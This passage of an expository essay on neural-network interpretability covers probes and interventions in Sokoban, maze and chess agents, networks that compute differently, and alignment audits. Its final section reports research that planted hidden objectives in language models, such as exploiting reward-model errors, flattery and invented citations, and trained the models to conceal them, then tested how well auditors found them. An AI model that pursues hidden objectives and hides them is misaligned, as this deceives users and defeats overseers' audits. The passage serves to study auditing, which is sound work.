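3. They fit a list of weights for each possible answer. The probe multiplies the activations by these weights, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total.
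4. They test the probe on new levels.
5. They train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, for comparison.

Comparing a probe on the network's activations with one on the raw input is necessary because the probe itself learns. If the raw-input probe does just as well, the probe on the activations may be computing the answer itself, not reading it from the network.

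An accurate probe shows that the agent's activations contain the information the probe was trained to predict, but the agent may not use it. Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal 1 when the cheese is to the mouse's left and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads b will be perfectly accurate even if only a affects the mouse's moves.

To test for use, researchers change the activations while the agent plays. They can set some to zero (ablation), copy in activations from a different situation (patching), or push them in a direction that a probe has found (steering). Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, steer by making the smallest change that raises the probe's total to a chosen value α:

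h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²,

where h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weights. If p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0.5) and α = 30, the total starts at 5. Adding p once raises it by |p|² = 25, so the new activations are (4, 4.5).

Interventions can mislead too. The network uses a to respond to the cheese, so changing b has no effect on the mouse and can wrongly suggest that the network ignores the cheese. A large push can also disrupt an agent in ways unrelated to the quantity of interest, so researchers need to compare it with random pushes of the same size.

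Researchers count most interventions as successful if the agent's moves change as predicted. The resulting score is therefore a behavioural measurement, and it depends on which levels they test and what they accept as success. Probe labels often come from behaviour too. Internal evidence is still useful because an explanation has to predict what happens when researchers edit particular activations, as well as what the agent does without edits.

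### Does the Sokoban agent plan?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play it without giving them a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. Their best all-round design has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move.

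Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to testing whether the agent planned. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra time. The agent solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future moves. Although the agent had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers forced it to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

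A planner would behave like this, but so might a network with many good rules of thumb. Extra time could also help such a network, for example by letting information about distant walls spread across its internal grid.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their probes had two targets for every square of the board:

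- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Each probe read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square, so it had just 160 weights. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy would be misleading, because if boxes never leave 90% of the squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw input. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions from its activations kept improving, as one would expect if the network was still refining a plan.

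To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of travel to the activations for squares at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
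|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The comparison with random directions therefore matters more than the raw success rate. It is convincing for the agent's route at every layer and for the box's route at layer 3, but less so for the box's route at layer 1.

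Bush and colleagues also found that the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes became accurate. This fits their explanation, but many abilities improve early in training, so the two changes could coincide without one causing the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, from around the same time, used standard difficult levels instead of specially built ones, and an intervention now had to change a particular move. The last column below uses a more lenient score, which counts a success if the researchers could induce at least one of the alternative moves without an obvious deadlock.

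| What the probe predicts | F1 | Moves changed as intended | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the activations along its direction almost never changed the agent's choice. From the probe's accuracy alone, a researcher might easily have concluded that the agent first picks a box and then works out how to move it.

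The low score for the agent's direction seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who could redirect the agent in over 90% of cases, but later work on the same network suggests a reason. The agent's own planned route affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. The difficult levels included many steps when it was pushing one, whereas in the specially built levels it was walking to another part of the board without a box. An intervention can therefore score low because it was made at steps when the agent wasn't using the information, even if the agent uses it at other steps.

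The internal evidence also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave the network time to finish its plan. When a circle began, the box probe's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at the same step of other episodes, and it then rose faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after circling for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

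The behavioural experiments with waiting already suggest that the agent circles to gain time. The probe also shows that the agent's plan was unusually poor when it started circling. Harder levels could partly explain this, but they alone wouldn't explain why waiting replaces circling so well.

### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's plan without a probe. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. In the simplest of these, a high activation on a square means that a box (or the agent) will move off it in a particular direction. Some channels represent moves due within about ten steps and others represent later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square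 in different directions.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore store most of the plan between steps, and not just because there are more of them.

Editing these channels also worked better than steering with the earlier probes. The lenient score rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, which is within the margin of error, and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given some weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, like activation b in the earlier example. Edits to the channels that hold the next move succeeded over 98% of the time, but those channels feed almost directly into the output, so the high success rate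 reveals little about planning.

The researchers then examined the kernels, the small grids of weights through which each square's activations affect its neighbours. They propose that the network builds a plan in five steps:

1. Weights that respond to the image activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
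3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop the route.
4. The same kernels carry negative values back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
5. Where routes compete for the same square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest wins.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active after the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero.

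This account goes further than the world-model theorem, which does not establish whether an agent uses its model. The agent's kernels encode where a push will move a box, and the network uses them to extend its plan. The account also led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 made longer routes stable enough for it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

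The 2025 work also revises an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, meaning that it doesn't generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. They had looked for such estimates and found none. The later study shows that the network does hold competing routes and select between them, but it mostly selects the one that connects first. This is usually the shorter route, because it takes fewer steps to build. The researchers used this tendency to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

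Whether this counts as planning depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. The network discards blocked routes and revises bad ones, which satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition reasonably well. A stricter definition might require the network to predict the return of each route, and the path channels don't appear to do that. Guez and colleagues were right that the agent was doing something like planning, but their behavioural tests couldn't have revealed how it chose between routes.

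The explanation is incomplete because the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They studied only one network in detail, though they found the same main mechanisms in four others. Sokoban agents of this design may also be unusually easy to interpret, because their activations form a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

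### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to move a mouse through a maze to some cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

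Mini and colleagues first tried to predict this choice from behaviour. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model with three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
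- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The third distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that responds only to how long the walk will take. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. But removing this distance reduces accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in 4 of the 13 networks they compared, the distance had either no effect or the opposite effect.

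"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. The statistics show that the network's choices are predictable, but they would also fit a single preference that weighs reaching the cheese against reaching the corner of the maze, or a set of navigation habits that involve no goal.

The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network and found that 11 of its 128 channels had high activations at the position of the cheese. To test what these channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely through the position of the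 cheese.

A broader test in the paper's appendix gave weaker support. It measured the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese channels carried only the position of the cheese, the first figure should be close to zero, but it is 70% of the figure beside it. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts. The test includes many squares where the cheese hardly matters, but the results still suggest that the channels carry other information that affects the mouse.

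In one experiment, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and set one activation out of 32,768, in a cheese channel, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A mouse with a 0.647 chance of making each move correctly would have only about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake. Redirection worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

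Another intervention helps show what the channels represent. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving through it. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The same subtraction worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference didn't make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. The edit therefore seems to remove information about cheese in a certain place rather than reduce a general tendency to seek it.

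This weakens the paper's description of the channels as representations of a goal. The experiments show where the network encodes the position of the cheese and that this position influences the mouse, but not why the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and ignores it in others. The later layers presumably determine which it does. The edited mouse also sometimes ignores the artificial cheese.

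### Look-ahead in chess

Chess programs such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network looks ahead by itself. The network reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without external search. This strength could come from looking ahead or from recognising moves that look good.

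Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. If the network didn't represent future moves, the square where a piece will land on the 3rd move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) should matter no more than unrelated squares. But copying in that square's activations at layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%.

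A probe also identified the 3rd move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. Together these results are good evidence of look-ahead on such puzzles. They don't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or that it compares different lines of play. The selection also favoured one kind of tactic. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece.

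*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the evidence to the 5th and 7th moves, although the 7th seems close to the limit. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines. When an intervention disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. But the mechanism varies with the type of position. Jenner and colleagues had found an attention head that carries information from the 3rd move back to the 1st. Cruz found that this head matters most when the opponent captures on the first square. Probes could also recover information about the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. As in Sokoban, the network may not use this information, or it may use it in a way that patching misses.

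Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that it gets wrong. They fed each layer's activations through the network's final output step to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes recovered the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interventions on that move still changed the probability of the correct 1st move.

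Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its later layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the result of the look-ahead.

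The steering experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore solutions that the network had found and discarded. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play would help with both the discarded solutions and the puzzles that no layer had solved. With steering, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

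A tester who saw only the final move would probably conclude that the network hadn't found the winning line, but the internal evidence shows that this is often wrong. A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would wrongly expect the network to play the winning move.

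## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

The Sokoban and chess studies each examined one kind of network. Researchers can also compare the internal structure of networks that behave alike, which tests the point of Block's lookup table experimentally. Most of the networks in these experiments draw a picture, add numbers or classify sentences. They aren't agents, because their outputs don't affect their next inputs. But an agent's policy is also a function that a network computes, so the same mismatch between behaviour and mechanism can occur in agents, though these experiments can't show how often it does.

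### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw almost exactly the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The image is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. The researchers could also map how strongly any neuron inside the network responds at each pixel.

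The first network, which generates an image of a skull, came from the website Picbreeder. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the networks behind those images to produce the next set. The site set no target. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

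In the Picbreeder network, the neuron maps become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The maps in the trained network are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face don't match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the image in ways that had no clear meaning and nearly always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network produce the matching halves of the image, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

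The trained network might have regular features spread over combinations of neurons, and maps of single neurons would miss them. Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations and also changed the weights in random directions, and the difference between the two networks remained. They selected the examples they printed, but tried to show both networks at their best and released the full set.

The comparison may still favour the evolved Picbreeder network, because testing networks by changing their weights resembles the process that produced it. That network reached the skull image through a long series of random changes, with people keeping the results they liked. If every change had ruined a network's image, that network would have had few descendants.

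A network's wiring also affects whether it learns regular features. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, randomised the other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its features were symmetrical. In other experiments, regular features depended on the number of layers and on which connections remained after pruning. Do and colleagues measure regularity by the share of weights that can change while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. A weight with almost no effect would also count towards this share, so the score partly measures robustness.

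Kumar and colleagues suggested that avoiding fractured representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, have since helped to develop an alternative, described in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). It trains a second network to reconstruct the first one's activations, and penalises the first for any that the second can't reconstruct. With this penalty, gradient descent produced a network that draws nearly the same butterfly but has much more regular neuron maps. Fractured representations therefore aren't an inevitable result of gradient descent.

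The evidence that large language models also have fractured representations is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, and they infer that it used different routines for the two sums. But a single routine that sometimes processed its input incorrectly could produce the same error. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but the skull example shows that correct output doesn't rule out a fractured representation.

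### Two ways to add on a clock

The skull networks differ in how tidily they represent a picture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe networks that appear to use different algorithms. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59, where counting restarts from zero after 58, and compared those that got every answer right.

In the simpler case of a 12-hour clock, both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart. To add 1 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 30 and 90 degrees, to get 120 degrees, which is the position of 4. A network that stores positions as sines and cosines has to multiply them to add the angles, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

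The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 and 3, this point is at 60 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 120. For 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on a clock, the halfway point is at 240 degrees. Doubling gives 480, which is 120 after a full turn. All the pairs that add up to 4 have halfway points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line the halfway point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which a ReLU network can easily compute.

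The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11, have their halfway point at the centre, which lies on every line. The formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c reflect this:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the second formula is the distance of the halfway point from the centre.

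| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 = 4 | 1 | 0 |

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The trained Pizza network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a nearly opposite pair that scores low on one circle can score higher on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

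"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs. Pizza averages the embeddings, which treats both inputs alike, while Clock multiplies them, which generally doesn't. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. It should be low for Pizza, whose score depends on that difference.

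| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The second measure uses only the network's output scores, so someone with the exact probabilities could calculate something very similar without looking inside the network. The answers alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two networks.

A network's attention mechanism, the part that can multiply information from the two inputs, largely determined which algorithm the network learned. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. About two thirds of their one-layer networks didn't arrange the numbers in clean circles and may have used other methods.

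Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and examined groups of first-layer neurons that respond to the same circle. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc expected from Pizza. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, while acknowledging "low level differences".

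The new analysis is good evidence that the networks share an early step, which weakens the original account of the Clock network. The networks still differ in their measured scores and gradients. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes, so researchers need to specify this before they can say two agents compute in the same way.

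### When the difference shows up later

A hidden difference matters most if it affects what a network does in new situations. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

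On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies with the lowest scores probably judged that one sentence implied the other because both contained the same words.

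The copies also disagreed on some examples in the standard test, where two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But their scores didn't indicate that they would differ so much elsewhere. The corner-seeking mouse poses the same problem, except that here every copy had the same training data and reward, and chance determined which rule each one learned.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that handled such sentences better and the copies that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Moving the weights from one basin to the other means passing through settings with a higher loss. A researcher could in principle find the two groups without the harder test, but would still need something like it to learn which group generalised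 better.

Internal differences can also affect how well a network survives damage and how quickly it learns something new. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and varied how the training rule adjusted each neuron. All the networks that learned to generalise used the same wave-based method, but they spread the work over different numbers of neurons. The researchers estimated this number from the outgoing weights as

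effective neurons = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²),

where a is the size of one neuron's outgoing weights. If half the neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, the formula gives half the total.

| | Standard training | Equal-sized learning signals for every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on new sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| After random deletion of neurons | Less robust | More robust |
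| Learning subtraction afterwards | About twice as fast | Slower |

The concentrated networks learned subtraction faster, largely by using neurons they had hardly used before. Neither arrangement was better overall, so there may be no single internal sign of a good solution. Accuracy differed slightly in this comparison, but when Sager and colleagues changed the rule after a network had learned addition, the computation spread across more neurons with no change in accuracy.

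Sheppard and colleagues' penalty for irregular activations also cut the median number of training steps before generalisation by a factor of about 12 in a transformer learning to divide modulo 97. That figure excludes the work of training the second network. The penalty may help in other ways, so the result doesn't show that regularity caused the improvement.

Other internal differences matter much less. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same sequence of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two classifiers' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations still differed, with a mean score of 0.139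 on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. The difference was still present after 50,000 further updates.

When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on these representations, the results for the two histories differed by 0.58 percentage points with 50 examples per digit, but by only 0.09 points with 500. The networks disagreed on about 3% of test images, so their behaviour was similar but not identical. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks with a simple transformation and lost little accuracy. Networks can therefore look different inside and still hold much the same information in a usable form.

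*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) studies networks that learn to play a game whose rule they have to discover, which is closer to the case of an agent. Different training runs seemed to settle on different rules of thumb about positions. Some helped the network learn a later rule, while others interfered strongly. Training copies of an agent on several new tasks, as the inductive-bias probe does with sequence predictors, could reveal such differences before they cause trouble.

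### Several explanations of one network

So far we have compared two networks and assumed that researchers can tell what each one computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

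They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still get every answer right when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "yes" and "no". They found 45,543 interpretations that fitted, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A made-up example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose the output depends on two neurons:

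| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output (3 × first − 2 × second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We could say that the first neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, and the second whether both are. The output is then "at least one, but not both". These descriptions fit every row, but they also fit if we swap them, counting only a 2 as "yes" for the first neuron and anything above 0 as "yes" for the second.

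We can distinguish the two interpretations by giving the network two zeros and setting the first neuron to 1. Under the first interpretation, the neuron now indicates that at least one input is 1, so the output should change to 1. Under the second, it still indicates that the inputs aren't both 1, so the output should stay at 0. The output is 3, which is nearer to 1 than to 0, so the first interpretation is right.

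Méloux and colleagues also used such interventions, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention, some for each algorithm. Having more than one match could be harmless. For example, if one layer computes a value and the next copies it, both are reasonable places to locate it. Perfect matches for two different algorithms are more serious, because the test is supposed to show which one the network uses.

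As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs on which an interpretation could fail, so testing an agent in many situations may rule out more interpretations. But the agent's network is also much larger, which could increase the number.

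The problem also appears in larger systems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds alternative groups of neurons that suffice for the same behaviour in real language models. These alternatives are common when the model is uncertain what to answer and less common when it is sure.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the candidates to one. It didn't in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two equally small explanations, leaving no principled way to choose between them. It also argues that even if a network really does implement one particular algorithm, researchers still need evidence that singles it out.

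Finding the smallest circuit is also difficult. If two neurons' contributions cancel exactly, removing either one disrupts the output, but removing both leaves it unchanged. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses networks like this to prove that searches which remove one component at a time can stop before reaching the smallest circuit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out that one example proves that a small circuit is enough, but proving that no smaller one would work requires ruling out every smaller circuit. A set of 20 components has 6,195 subsets containing one to four components.

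Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Such tests should eliminate some explanations, though Méloux and colleagues don't show that only one would remain. The results also depend on how researchers run the tests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and finds that evidence from circuits is not robust to them, which is a particular problem for anyone submitting such evidence to a regulator.

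Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps them control it, rather than require a unique one. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The account of the Sokoban agent's planning meets this standard well, because researchers used it to work out which weights to strengthen so that the agent could solve a much larger level.

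This standard is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do in a situation nobody has tried. Two explanations that fit every test so far can predict different results on the next one, as rival reward functions can, so researchers need a further test like the intervention that settled the XOR example.

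## Audits of language-model agents

A developer deciding whether to release a language model has the same difficulty as the researchers who studied the XOR network, because several explanations of the model fit everything it has done so far. Mistakes matter more here because the model may go on to write software or manage email with little supervision. Unlike a mouse in a gridworld, the model can also read the tester's instructions and may detect that it is being tested.

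In an alignment audit, researchers investigate whether a model has objectives or habits that its developer didn't intend. Nobody knows the right answer for a new model, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted such an objective or habit.

### Audits with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. They first trained it on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained to perform.

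Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts designed to elicit signs of the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that people can often recognise. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, and it didn't find the objective.

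The game suggests that access helps but doesn't show which kind matters. A team that searches the training data may find the documents about reward models without learning anything about the network. Only one team had to rely on messages alone, so skill or luck could also explain part of the difference.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, which they could run thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One copy flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. The versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not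 to confess:

- To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it.
- To discourage confessions, they collected conversations in which the model had confessed and rewrote its answers. The weaker method trains on the rewritten answers. The stronger method also penalises the original confessions.

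The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned one model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
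| One of three extra ways to prompt the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool (average of five) | 35–36% |
| One of those five, which steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The average for white-box tools is calculated from the figures that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each version. The three extra ways to prompt the model were choosing the first words of its answer, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text. None of them involves reading activations.

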